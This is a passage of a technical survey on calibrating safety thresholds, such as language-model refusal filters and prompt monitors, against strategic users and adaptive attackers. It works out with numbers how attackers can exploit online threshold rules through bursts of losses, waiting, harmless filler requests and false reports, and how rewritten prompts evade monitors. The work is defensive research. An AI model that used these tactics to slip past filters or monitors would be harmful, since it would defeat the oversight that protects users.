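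*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt, 2021) points out that real data often lack this cluster just above the threshold. American credit scores from 2003 showed no jump at 620, a common cutoff for the best loan rates. Scores on New York school exams jumped at the pass mark when teachers could adjust their own students' results, but not after a 2012 grading reform. In a field experiment in Kenya, researchers paid people if an app classified them as high earners. Even participants who knew the app's formula responded erratically, though usually in the right direction. Those who didn't know it often changed the wrong things.

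Jagadeesan and colleagues also prove that if some users respond perfectly and a random share never respond, no cutoff is optimal for the data it produces, and repeated retraining alternates between two values. As in the moving-cutoff example, the strategic users leave a gap in the data that makes a different cutoff look better. When responses are noisy, the gap fills in and stable cutoffs exist again.

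A scripted attack on a language model probably resembles what the teachers did more than what the Kenyan participants did, because a script can try many wordings and keep one that passes.

### Calibrating against a list of responses

Strategic Conformal Prediction, a method by Csillag and colleagues, calibrates on the worst score each person could produce using a listed set of alterations. Subtracting 0.05 from every score is a simple case of this. The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − α, the prediction set contains the true outcome under every listed alteration simultaneously.

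Formally, the alterations must not depend on the threshold, although real users react to it. The operator can satisfy this condition by listing how users would respond to every possible threshold. The guarantee covers the whole list, including the response to the threshold the operator eventually picks. The true outcome must also stay fixed, so the method covers a student who hides signs of dropping out but not one who decides to stay because of the prediction.

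Csillag and colleagues suggest two main ways to build the list. One gives users a benefit and a cost and computes their best response. The other simulates users who try a few small changes at each step and keep the best, with more steps representing more effort.

In the main experiments, students tried to make a model rule out dropping out, spammers tried to make a filter rule out spam, and online sellers tried to raise predicted revenue. With a 90% target, the method covered the true outcome in 87% to 92% of cases, compared with 15% to 76% for ordinary conformal prediction. Ordinary conformal prediction did worst on spam, where the method raised coverage from 15% to 91%. But the method also added 1.06 labels to the average prediction set, which is a lot when the only labels are "spam" and "not spam". Retraining the model on manipulated data beforehand cut the increase to 0.38 labels.

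These tests mostly used the same kind of manipulation for calibration and testing. Coverage held when simulated users put in less effort than the operator had assumed, but generally fell below the target when they put in more, unless the operator had already assumed so much effort that more would hardly change the scores.

The theory offers little help with such errors because it bounds the lost coverage by the average total variation distance between the real response and the closest listed one. If both are deterministic and differ even slightly, that distance is 1 and the bound is trivial. Yet in the moving-cutoff example, users who can lower their scores by 0.06 instead of 0.05 raise the pass rate only from 10% to 11%. Csillag and colleagues recommend adding randomness to the simulated responses, but this improves the bound only if the distributions of simulated and real responses then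 overlap.

### Loosening the threshold in small steps

*Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) assumes only that a small change in the deployed threshold has a small effect on losses, so it does not need a list of responses. Specifically, it assumes that if the deployed threshold changes by d, the distribution of losses at any fixed threshold moves by at most γd in Wasserstein-1 distance. This is the average distance that losses must move to turn one distribution into the other. The expected loss at that fixed threshold therefore also changes by at most γd.

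The operator starts at a safe threshold where the loss is zero. In each round it collects n new cases under the current threshold, λ_old, and deploys the smallest λ for which

average loss at λ on the new cases + c + τ(λ_old − λ) ≤ α.

Here c allows for sampling error, and the last term, the guard, allows for how users respond to the looser threshold. If τ is at least γ, the guard covers the largest increase in risk that their response can cause. The process stops when a round makes too little progress.

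The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the risk is at most α at every deployment. The final risk is also at least α − Δα, where the operator chooses the tolerance Δα, so the system doesn't end up far too cautious. If n is too small for the chosen tolerance, the operator must stay at the safe threshold.

The experiment simulated automatic credit approval with a public data set in which half of the sampled applicants had a serious delinquency. The loss was 1 when the system approved such an applicant. With α = 0.3, Δα = 0.082, δ = 0.1 and 2,000 cases per round, the final risk stayed below 0.3 whenever τ was at least γ, which Li and colleagues estimated to be no more than 1.38. The risk also stayed below 0.3 for some smaller values of τ, such as 0.5. A target of 0.3 is lenient because it allows the system to approve 60% of the applicants who will become delinquent.

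A version for tail risk limits the average of the worst 10% of losses, but it requires a guard ten times as large relative to γ. The experiment used 10,000 cases per round.

In the simulation, applicants who could pass by lowering their predicted risk by 0.3 lowered it by the full 0.3 (or to zero), even if a smaller change would have been enough. This spreads out the altered scores, which helps the assumption about γ hold. The assumption fails when users move only as far as necessary, because their scores cluster just below the cutoff. In the moving-cutoff example, 15% of scores are below 0.10 when the deployed cutoff is 0.10. If the cutoff is very slightly higher, the cluster is above 0.10 and only 10% of scores are below it. This tiny change in the cutoff changes the loss at 0.10 by 0.05, so no finite γ is large enough.

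The algorithm can still work in that example. The operator begins by refusing everything, so nobody has a reason to reword. Ignoring sampling error, τ = 1 allows a first cutoff of 0.05, because 0.05 of the scores lie below it and the guard adds another 0.05. Users respond, and 10% of harmful requests pass. A cutoff of 0.10 then looks safe in the log, but the guard prevents the operator from moving to it. With τ = 0.5, the first cutoff would be about 0.067 and 11.7% would pass. The rate would stay above the target because the algorithm never tightens a threshold. An operator who isn't sure of γ should therefore start with a large τ and accept slower progress.

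### Waiting for the system to settle

Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, aim for valid coverage after repeated retraining has settled. At equilibrium, the predictor f* is the best one for the data that its own deployment produces. They assume that the data distribution is L-sensitive, meaning that

TV(D(f), D(g)) ≤ L × (distance between f and g)

for any two predictors f and g. Their main algorithm deploys a predictor, collects data, retrains, and repeats. It discards the early rounds, averages the later predictors and deploys the average. It then calibrates ordinary prediction sets on a fresh sample.

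If the final predictor is within e of equilibrium, coverage at equilibrium is at least 1 − α − Le. This follows from the total variation bound for changed test cases, because the distance between the fresh sample's distribution and the equilibrium distribution is at most Le.

They also prove that for L ≥ 1, no method can guarantee both coverage and informative prediction sets in every L-sensitive environment. For example, a lender might predict one repayment rate for everybody. In one possible world the true rate is always slightly above the prediction, and in another it is always slightly below. Retraining pushes the prediction towards 100% in the first world and towards 0% in the second. If the difference is small enough, the lender can't tell from n cases which world it is in, so its only safe prediction set is the uninformative "repays or defaults".

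For L < 1, feedback magnifies an estimation error by a factor of 1/(1 − L). Errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the required data grow in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². The theorem gives only this rate of growth, without constants or logarithmic factors, so it does not establish Mahrous and Di Pietro's conclusion that an operator with L = 0.7 needs roughly 11 times as much data (1/0.3²) as one without strategic users. In their simulations, the required sample size fits 107/(1 − L)² + 97, which gives 204 cases at L = 0 and about 1,286 at L = 0.7, or 6.3 times as many.

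The value of L also depends on the units of measurement. In the lending example, L is the effect of a loan on repayment multiplied by the density of applicants per unit of credit score. If the lender measures scores from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, L falls by a factor of 100, even though borrowers behave the same way. An operator who estimates L in a pilot must therefore justify the scale before comparing the estimate with 1. The coverage bound doesn't depend on the units, because they cancel in the product Le.

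The data are not always L-sensitive when users' responses change smoothly with the classifier, although Mahrous and Di Pietro state that they are. Suppose 5% of users always put their score exactly at the cutoff. If the cutoff moves by 0.001, their scores also move by 0.001, which is a smooth response. But the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is at least 0.05 however small the move is, so no finite L works.

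Earlier work such as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) measures sensitivity with the Wasserstein-1 distance, which stays small when a cluster moves slightly. *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss* (2024) describes the total variation condition as only "slightly stronger", but the difference is large for users at a cutoff. Switching to the Wasserstein distance between scores would not fix the coverage bound, because moving 5% of scores a tiny distance across a cutoff still changes the pass rate by five percentage points.

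The most important limitation for setting thresholds is that the theorem assumes the data depend on the predictor but not on the cutoff calibrated in the last step. If users also respond to the cutoff, the fresh calibration sample is out of date as soon as the operator deploys the new cutoff.

In a test on the same credit data with simulated manipulation of varying strength, coverage from ordinary calibration on historical data fell well below 90% as manipulation grew. The equilibrium method stayed close to 90%, but its intervals were much wider when manipulation was strong. These figures describe coverage after the system has settled. If a lender retrains monthly and needs 12 rounds to settle, the theorem does not guarantee coverage for borrowers assessed during that year. It also assumes that an equilibrium exists, which is not always true, as the moving cutoff shows. For an operator who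 can't tolerate a month of low coverage, Li and colleagues' guarantee is more useful because it holds at every deployment, provided that τ is large enough.

### What if the operator misjudges its users?

All three methods rely on some estimate of how strongly users respond. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023), in *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, show how much error a wrong estimate can cause. For any two different assumptions about the relative costs of changing each feature, they construct a population where each assumption has a classifier that labels everyone correctly, but a classifier that is perfect under one assumption can do no better than a coin flip under the other. This is a worst case, because the population is constructed for that particular pair of assumptions.

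In the moving-cutoff example, underestimating users' reach by 0.01 raises the share of harmful requests let through by only one percentage point, because the scores are evenly spread. If 30% of harmful requests scored between 0.10 and 0.11, the same error could let that entire 30% through. An operator can check for such concentrations in scores collected before users had reason to adapt.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend choosing the classifier with the best worst-case performance over a set of plausible costs. For the moving cutoff, an operator who believes that users can lower their scores by 0.03 to 0.08 would set t = 0.02. If the true figure is 0.03, only 5% of harmful requests pass, but the service refuses more benign requests than it needs to. Jagadeesan and colleagues similarly find that, within a broad class of behavioural models, assuming that everybody is perfectly informed and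 rational leads to the strictest cutoff and the highest social burden.

How hard it is for users to adapt may also depend on the rule itself, as when a stricter cutoff prompted somebody to publish a rewording guide. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) accounts for this dependence when choosing a classifier, and reports better accuracy than a method that does not.

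Keeping the cutoff secret gives limited protection. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) notes that people still try to improve their outcomes when they can't see the rule. It models the changes users can make as a graph, with a link from one set of features to another if a user can get from the first to the second. Secrecy makes users adapt less accurately, as it did in Kenya, but it doesn't remove any links, and anyone who can resubmit a request learns from each refusal.

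Another option is to learn from deployments without modelling users. *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling* (2026) does this for populations that mix unknown types of response. Its search is guaranteed to get close to a point where small changes no longer reduce the risk, but the risk there may still be above α.

### When the system causes the shift itself

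A system can also change its own data by behaving differently. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, consider an agent with a safe policy π₀, whose risk is known to be acceptable, and a new policy π that performs better but may be unsafe. A policy gives the probability of each action in each context, such as each answer to a prompt. The operator deploys a mixture with probabilities proportional to

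min(π(a | x), β·π₀(a | x)).

If the safe policy gives an answer with probability 0.01 and the new policy gives it with probability 0.20, β = 5 caps the probability at 0.05 before rescaling. A smaller β keeps the agent closer to the safe policy.

The operator estimates the risk at each β by reweighting past cases with likelihood ratios, which the system can compute here from its own probabilities. The search starts at the safest β and stops before the first value that fails the weighted test. It follows this order because the expected loss may not change monotonically with β.

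The expected loss is then at most α + max(α, B − α)·s, where s is the average relative change in the chosen β when one case in the data is replaced. With α = 0.2, B = 1 and s = 0.05, the bound is 0.24. The exact weights take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem doesn't cover.

In one experiment, a small language model proposed sequences for a synthetic problem that imitates the design of biological molecules. Without control, over 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. The method kept this rate near the chosen limit, and limits somewhat above 60% gave slightly better solutions than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. In another experiment, where a system chose which data to learn from, the method held violations to the 20% target on three data sets.

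None of these tests included users who reacted to the new policy. Prinster and colleagues assume that the environment is stationary and that the distribution of contexts stays stable. Suppose a safe policy answers 10% of chemistry questions, a new one answers 50%, and 2% of the questions are harmful under both. If each policy answers harmful and harmless questions at the same rate, reweighting correctly predicts that harmful answers will rise from 0.2% to 1% of questions. But if people hear that the system now answers more questions and the harmful share grows to 10%, harmful answers will actually rise to 5% of questions. The estimate stays at 1% because the likelihood ratio for answering is still 5.

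The operator therefore needs a separate limit on how users will respond. If their response shifts the distribution of prompts by at most ρ in total variation distance, and the losses for a given prompt and answer stay the same, the bound on expected loss rises by Bρ. In the chemistry example ρ is 0.08, so the bound allows harmful answers to 9% of questions, nearly twice the true figure. The operator can't calculate ρ from the policy's probabilities, because it depends on what users decide to send.

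## Can the threshold be corrected during an attack?

An operator who cannot predict what users will send can still watch the losses and adjust the threshold after each case. Suppose the system handles case t at threshold λₜ, and the operator then learns the loss Lₜ. The simplest online rule sets the next threshold to

λₜ₊₁ = max(0, λₜ + η(Lₜ − α)).

The threshold λ tightens after a loss above the target α and relaxes after a loss below it. The step size η controls how far it moves. The rule also requires a safe setting, so we assume the loss is always zero once λ reaches 1. With α = 0.10, η = 0.05 and B = 1, a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.045, and a loss-free round lowers it by 0.005.

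### Adding up the updates

The average loss over T rounds has a simple bound:

1. λ never exceeds 1 + η(B − α), or 1.045 in the example. Below 1, a single update adds at most 0.045. From 1 upwards the loss is zero, so the threshold falls.

2. Taking the maximum with 0 can only raise the result, so each update satisfies λₜ₊₁ − λₜ ≥ η(Lₜ − α). Adding up all T updates gives λ_{T+1} − λ₁ ≥ η(L₁ + … + L_T − Tα).

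3. Rearranging this and using step 1 gives

(L₁ + … + L_T)/T ≤ α + (1 + η(B − α) − λ₁)/(ηT).

If λ₁ = 0, the average over 1,000 rounds exceeds α by at most 1.045/50, or about 0.021. Because λ never falls below 0, the same limit applies to any 1,000 consecutive rounds.

The argument involves no probability, so it doesn't need exchangeability. The attacker can know the current threshold and choose every case, and users can adapt to each new setting. The loss doesn't have to fall steadily as the threshold gets stricter, as long as it is zero from λ = 1 upwards. The operator needs to know the loss only at the threshold in use, whereas ordinary calibration needs the whole loss curve.

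### Bursts, waiting and filler requests

An attacker who starts at λ = 0 can cause 23 losses in a row. After 22 losses λ is 0.990, still below 1, and the next loss raises it to 1.035. Eight loss-free rounds then bring λ just below 1 again. Each loss takes nine loss-free rounds to undo, so from then on the attacker can cause one loss in every ten rounds. This adds up to 120 losses in 1,000 rounds, the most that the bound allows.

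An attacker can instead wait 207 loss-free rounds for λ to return to 0, then cause another burst of 23 losses. Repeating this cycle causes 23 losses in every 230 rounds, exactly the 10% that the operator agreed to tolerate.

Without the floor at 0, 1,000 quiet rounds could lower λ to −5, and an attacker could then cause 134 losses in a row before the system reached its safe setting.

Attackers and honest users also share the permitted losses. If 5% of requests come from attackers who cause a loss whenever λ is below 1, they use up half of the permitted 10%, so the rule tightens until honest users' average loss is about 0.053. If attackers send 10% of requests, λ stays close to 1 and honest users permanently get almost the strictest setting.

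Attackers who want to harm honest users can send harmless requests, because each one relaxes the threshold. If these requests make up half of the total, honest users can have an average loss of 0.20 while the overall average stays at 0.10.

### A long-run average is not a promise about the next case

The online rule limits the average of past losses for any sequence of cases, but it does not bound the expected loss of the next case, as the ordinary guarantee does when cases are exchangeable. For example, when λ is 0, an attacker with a request that works at that setting can cause a loss with certainty.

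An operator can also control the long-run average loss without learning anything from the data, so a good online method has to do more than meet its bound. For example, the operator could run the system at λ = 1 for nine rounds, at λ = 0 for one round, and repeat. The average loss would never exceed 0.10 by more than a small start-up term, even though the thresholds don't depend on the data.

An operator can have both guarantees by calibrating a threshold λ̂ in the ordinary way and using it instead of 0 as the minimum threshold. The guarantee for honest users still holds because the deployed threshold is never looser than λ̂, and the summing argument still applies. With λ̂ = 0.70, the longest burst falls from 23 losses to seven, and the greatest excess over 1,000 rounds falls from 0.021 to 0.007.

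### Choosing the step size

A larger η ends a burst sooner but makes the threshold less stable. The table gives the results for α = 0.10 and B = 1, starting from λ = 0.

| Step size η | Losses in a row before λ passes 1 | Greatest excess over α in 1,000 rounds | Loss-free rounds to return to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 112 | 0.101 | 1,008 |
| 0.05 | 23 | 0.021 | 207 |
| 0.20 | 6 | 0.006 | 54 |

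With η = 0.20, a single loss from an honest user raises the threshold by 0.18 for everyone. The system then swings between too strict and too loose, and a patient attacker has to wait only 54 rounds between bursts. At every step size, nine loss-free rounds undo the increase from one loss, because the ratio of the increase per loss to the decrease per loss-free round depends only on α.

### From prediction sets to decisions

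The online rule grew out of adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, developed for prediction sets. Instead of the threshold, they adjust the error rate αₜ at which the system calibrates its next set:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ),

where errₜ is 1 if the set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. If αₜ falls below 0, the set includes every answer and cannot miss. If αₜ rises above 1, the set is empty and must miss. Both extremes push αₜ back, so the long-run error rate converges to α from either side. The rule with λ limits the average only from above, because a system at λ = 0 may have no losses at all.

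Gibbs and Candès used a step size of γ = 0.005, which gave stable results. With this γ and a starting value of 0.10, their bound on the gap between the error rate and its target is 0.181 after 1,000 rounds and 0.018 after 10,000. Their theory supports larger steps when the data change faster.

In tests on share-price volatility, the fixed version of the method, which never adapted, failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version stayed near 90% coverage over two-year windows. The paper's main figure shows four of the 12 shares tested, chosen because the fixed version had clearly failed on them, but the adaptive version did well on all 12.

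Feldman, Ringel and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to general losses in *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings*. Their method, Rolling RC, adds η(Lₜ − α) to a calibration parameter. It works for any bounded loss, provided that the full set of answers has a loss below the target α and the empty set has a loss above it. They state that the average loss over T rounds comes within C/T of α, but the constant C in their main text should be divided by the step size η. Without that division, the bound would limit the excess over 1,000 rounds to 0.0012 in the running example, whereas the average loss in the attack with 120 losses exceeds α by 0.020.

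In one test, a model estimated the distance to every point in a road scene, with a target of covering 80% of the pixels. Coverage averaged 80.00%, and the intervals averaged 18 metres wide.

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the update directly to decisions, such as how much room a robot gives to pedestrians. A robot cannot always become safe immediately, so they assume only that the average loss is acceptable over any K consecutive rounds at safe settings. In the notation used here, the average loss is then at most

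α + ((λ_safe − λ₁)/η + K)/T.

With K = 1, the excess over 1,000 rounds is again 0.021, and with K = 10, it is 0.030. A language-model service would have a similar delay if it tightened its filter but still had to answer the requests it had already accepted.

In simulations with recorded pedestrians, their robot reached its goal faster than one that used adaptive conformal inference, at every step size they tried. But it collided with people when the step size was too small. The target was an average distance of at least two metres from people, which a robot can meet by staying far away most of the time and coming dangerously close once.

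### Controlling the worst losses

An average can hide a few very bad outcomes. Suppose one system has a loss of 0.10 on every request, while another has a loss of 0.01 on 90% of requests and 0.91 on the rest. Both average 0.10. Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, distinguishes them by averaging only the worst share 1 − β of the losses. With β = 0.90, it is 0.10 for the first system and 0.91 for the second. For losses L₁ to L_T the formula is

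CVaR = min over c of { c + [max(L₁ − c, 0) + … + max(L_T − c, 0)] / ((1 − β)T) },

where the best c is the point at which the worst losses begin.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, control this quantity online. The operator doesn't know the best c in advance, so a second update learns an estimate cₜ. The threshold then responds to cₜ + max(Lₜ − cₜ, 0)/(1 − β) instead of Lₜ. With β = 0.85, the part of a loss above cₜ counts almost seven times as much.

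The CVaR of the realised losses is provably at most α + C/√T after T rounds, even if the attacker sees the current threshold before choosing the loss. The C/√T excess shrinks much more slowly than the basic rule's 1/T excess. With β = 0.85 and losses between 0 and 1, the largest term in the bound is 0.43 after 1,000 rounds and 0.04 after 100,000.

If every loss is 0 or 1, an operator doesn't need the second update. Keeping CVaR at or below 0.10 with β = 0.85 then means keeping the failure rate at or below 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%, which the basic rule can do with a lower target. The new method is useful when some failures are much worse than others.

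In the main experiment, a small Llama model answered prompts, and the system withheld answers whose toxicity score was above a threshold. The target for CVaR, the average of the worst 15% of losses, was 0.10. Realised CVaR stayed close to the target whether the mix of answers was stable, gradually became more toxic or changed in sudden jumps. A fixed threshold calibrated on the first 1,000 samples was far too strict. The method also kept the CVaR of a portfolio of American shares and government bonds near its target from 1991 to 2025, with modest rises during crises.

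These tests are easier than the attacks the theorem covers. The toxic answers followed a preset schedule and did not react to the threshold. Chen and colleagues also discarded the first 100 rounds, when a burst of toxic answers would do the most damage if the threshold started out loose. The "human" toxicity ratings came from another classifier.

### When the operator sees only some of the losses

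Checking every case is often too expensive. *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2025) studies feedback that arrives at random with a known probability p. When feedback arrives, the operator multiplies the threshold update by 1/p. Otherwise, the operator leaves the threshold unchanged. With p = 0.10 in the running example, an observed loss raises λ by 0.45, and an observed success lowers it by 0.05.

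The threshold then moves by the right amount on average, and the guarantee applies to the expected average loss. Over 1,000 rounds, the expected excess is at most 0.029, compared with 0.021 under full feedback. An attacker who causes a loss in every round triggers the safe setting after three observed losses. By then the attacker has caused 30 losses on average, and sometimes many more.

This works only if the chance that an answer is checked doesn't depend on its loss. User complaints don't meet this condition, because users decide when to complain. The operator can meet it by waiting until the system has answered and then randomly picking which answers to check, so that an attacker can't know which ones will be checked.

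Sometimes the operator learns the right answer only if the system's output included it. For example, a doctor might choose a diagnosis from a list of suggestions or report that the right one is missing. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) studies this problem with an attacker who reacts to the system.

The basic rule still works here, because it depends only on whether the list missed the answer. But after a miss the operator can't tell how much longer the list should have been, which makes it harder to find a threshold that keeps lists short. Yang and colleagues' method picks at random from K candidate thresholds, gradually favouring those with low penalties. A miss gets a high penalty, and a list that contains the answer gets a penalty that rises slightly with its length. When the list contains the answer,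 the operator can work out how every candidate would have done, and after a miss they can still tell that all shorter lists would have missed too.

The paper analyses the method's regret, which is its total penalty minus that of the best single threshold in hindsight, and argues that low regret keeps the miss rate near its target. The published argument is circular because one term in the bound equals the miss rate minus the target, which is the quantity the bound is supposed to limit.

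A more direct argument shows that a method whose average regret goes to zero must also have a miss rate that goes to zero. The threshold that lists every answer never misses, and with a target of 15% the loss is 0.595 higher for a miss than for a success, apart from a length term that vanishes as T grows. This is safe, but with enough rounds the lists become longer than the target requires.

In the 50,000-round ImageNet test, the miss rate approached the 15% target even when the scoring function changed over time. In a test on predicting aircraft noise, the method stayed below its 10% target and produced larger sets than a method with full feedback. Neither test included an attacker who adapted.

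### Paying for labels

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) goes further and assumes that the operator never learns whether a deployed answer was right. In each of T rounds, the system asks for the correct label with probability T^(−1/3), for example by passing the case to a human expert, and otherwise outputs a prediction set. Each label shows how every candidate threshold would have done on that case, and the system then favours the better ones.

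If the operator chooses a coverage level β and M candidate thresholds, expected coverage is at least

β − (2√(ln M) + 1)/T^(1/3).

Queries count as misses in this formula. With 32 candidates and 8,584 rounds, the system queries about 5% of cases. The subtracted term is 0.23, so a level of 0.90 guarantees only 67% coverage. With a million rounds, the query rate falls to 1% and the guarantee rises to 85%.

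Skalse and colleagues tested the method on a monitor that sorts prompts into one safe class and 13 kinds of risk. The monitor's accuracy was 78.5% on ordinary prompts and 59.1% on prompts rewritten to evade detection. Coverage stayed above the guaranteed level on both, though the rewritten prompts needed larger prediction sets. Adaptive conformal inference, which received every label, produced smaller sets at similar coverage, but they found the difference in size surprisingly small.

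The proof assumes an oblivious adversary, who fixes the whole sequence of cases in advance. This attacker may know the classifier and the algorithm but cannot respond to what the system does. An adaptive adversary chooses each case after seeing earlier outputs, as people who attack language models usually do. The distinction doesn't matter for the basic online rule, because its bound holds for every sequence and the rule makes no random choices.

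Whether the attacker adapts can matter when a method makes random choices. The coverage result of Skalse and colleagues probably extends to adaptive attackers who can't tell in advance which rounds will be queries. It relies on comparing the system with the threshold that includes every label, which covers the right one whatever the attacker sends. Their regret result, which also concerns set size, is harder to interpret because it compares the system with another threshold on the same cases, and an adaptive attacker would have sent different cases if the system had used that threshold.

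### Why false reports defeat the bound

If users report the losses, the bound limits only the average reported loss, because the sum in the proof contains reported losses. An attacker who causes a loss in every round and reports none keeps λ at 0, so the recorded average is 0 while the true average is 1. If false reports hide a loss of 1 in 5% of rounds, the true long-run average can reach 0.15 while the recorded average meets the target of 0.10.

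False complaints undermine the first step of the proof, which relies on losses stopping once λ reaches 1. A hundred false complaints in a row raise λ from 0 to 4.5. Every user then gets the safest setting for about 700 rounds, even if nobody complains again.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) proposes a filter that prevents this. When λ is at least 1, the operator knows that the true loss is zero and can ignore any report of a loss, so λ never exceeds 1.045. The filter doesn't help against false reports at lower thresholds. Wang and colleagues also derive a bound for errors that an adversary chooses, but for the unfiltered rule it is never below 1, so it doesn't show how large the damage is.

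Random mistakes in the reports make the system too cautious, because successes outnumber misses and so more successes are misreported as misses than the reverse. If the target miss rate is 10% and 5% of reports are wrong, the rule settles where 10% of reports are misses, but the true miss rate is only 5.6%. In the paper's test on CIFAR-100, random mistakes pushed the ordinary rule's coverage close to 100%, and its sets grew to include nearly all 100 labels. The filter reduced this problem but did not remove it.

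The second remedy measures errors in users' reports. In some rounds the system deliberately returns either every label or none, so the operator knows the correct report and can compare it with the one received. After 50 probes, the corrected rule stayed close to 90% coverage. A user could defeat this by reporting honestly when the set is empty or full and lying otherwise. Empty-set probes are also unsuitable for many safety systems, where the equivalent would be causing harm on purpose.

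### Recalibrating as data accumulates

Even without an attack, an operator may want to recalibrate every day as new cases arrive. Each recalibration could, by chance, produce a threshold that is too loose, so repeating it makes at least one such failure more likely. According to *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, even a correction that makes the threshold safe with high probability at one calibration size will fail infinitely often if the operator keeps adding data and recalibrating.

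Anytime-valid risk control instead guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold in the sequence has risk at or below α. The operator can inspect the results as often as it likes and stop collecting data when the threshold is good enough. This guarantee requires a larger safety margin. With a 0/1 loss, α = 0.10 and δ = 0.10, the formula keeps the system at λmax until it has 53 cases. The average calibration loss can be at most 0.066 with 1,000 cases and 0.088 with 10,000.

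The proof assumes that the cases are independent draws from one distribution, or that the operator knows exactly how the distribution has changed. Neither condition holds if somebody publishes a jailbreak after calibration, however carefully the operator has allowed for repeated checks. The online rule responds to a new jailbreak only after the jailbreak has caused losses and somebody has recognised and correctly reported them.
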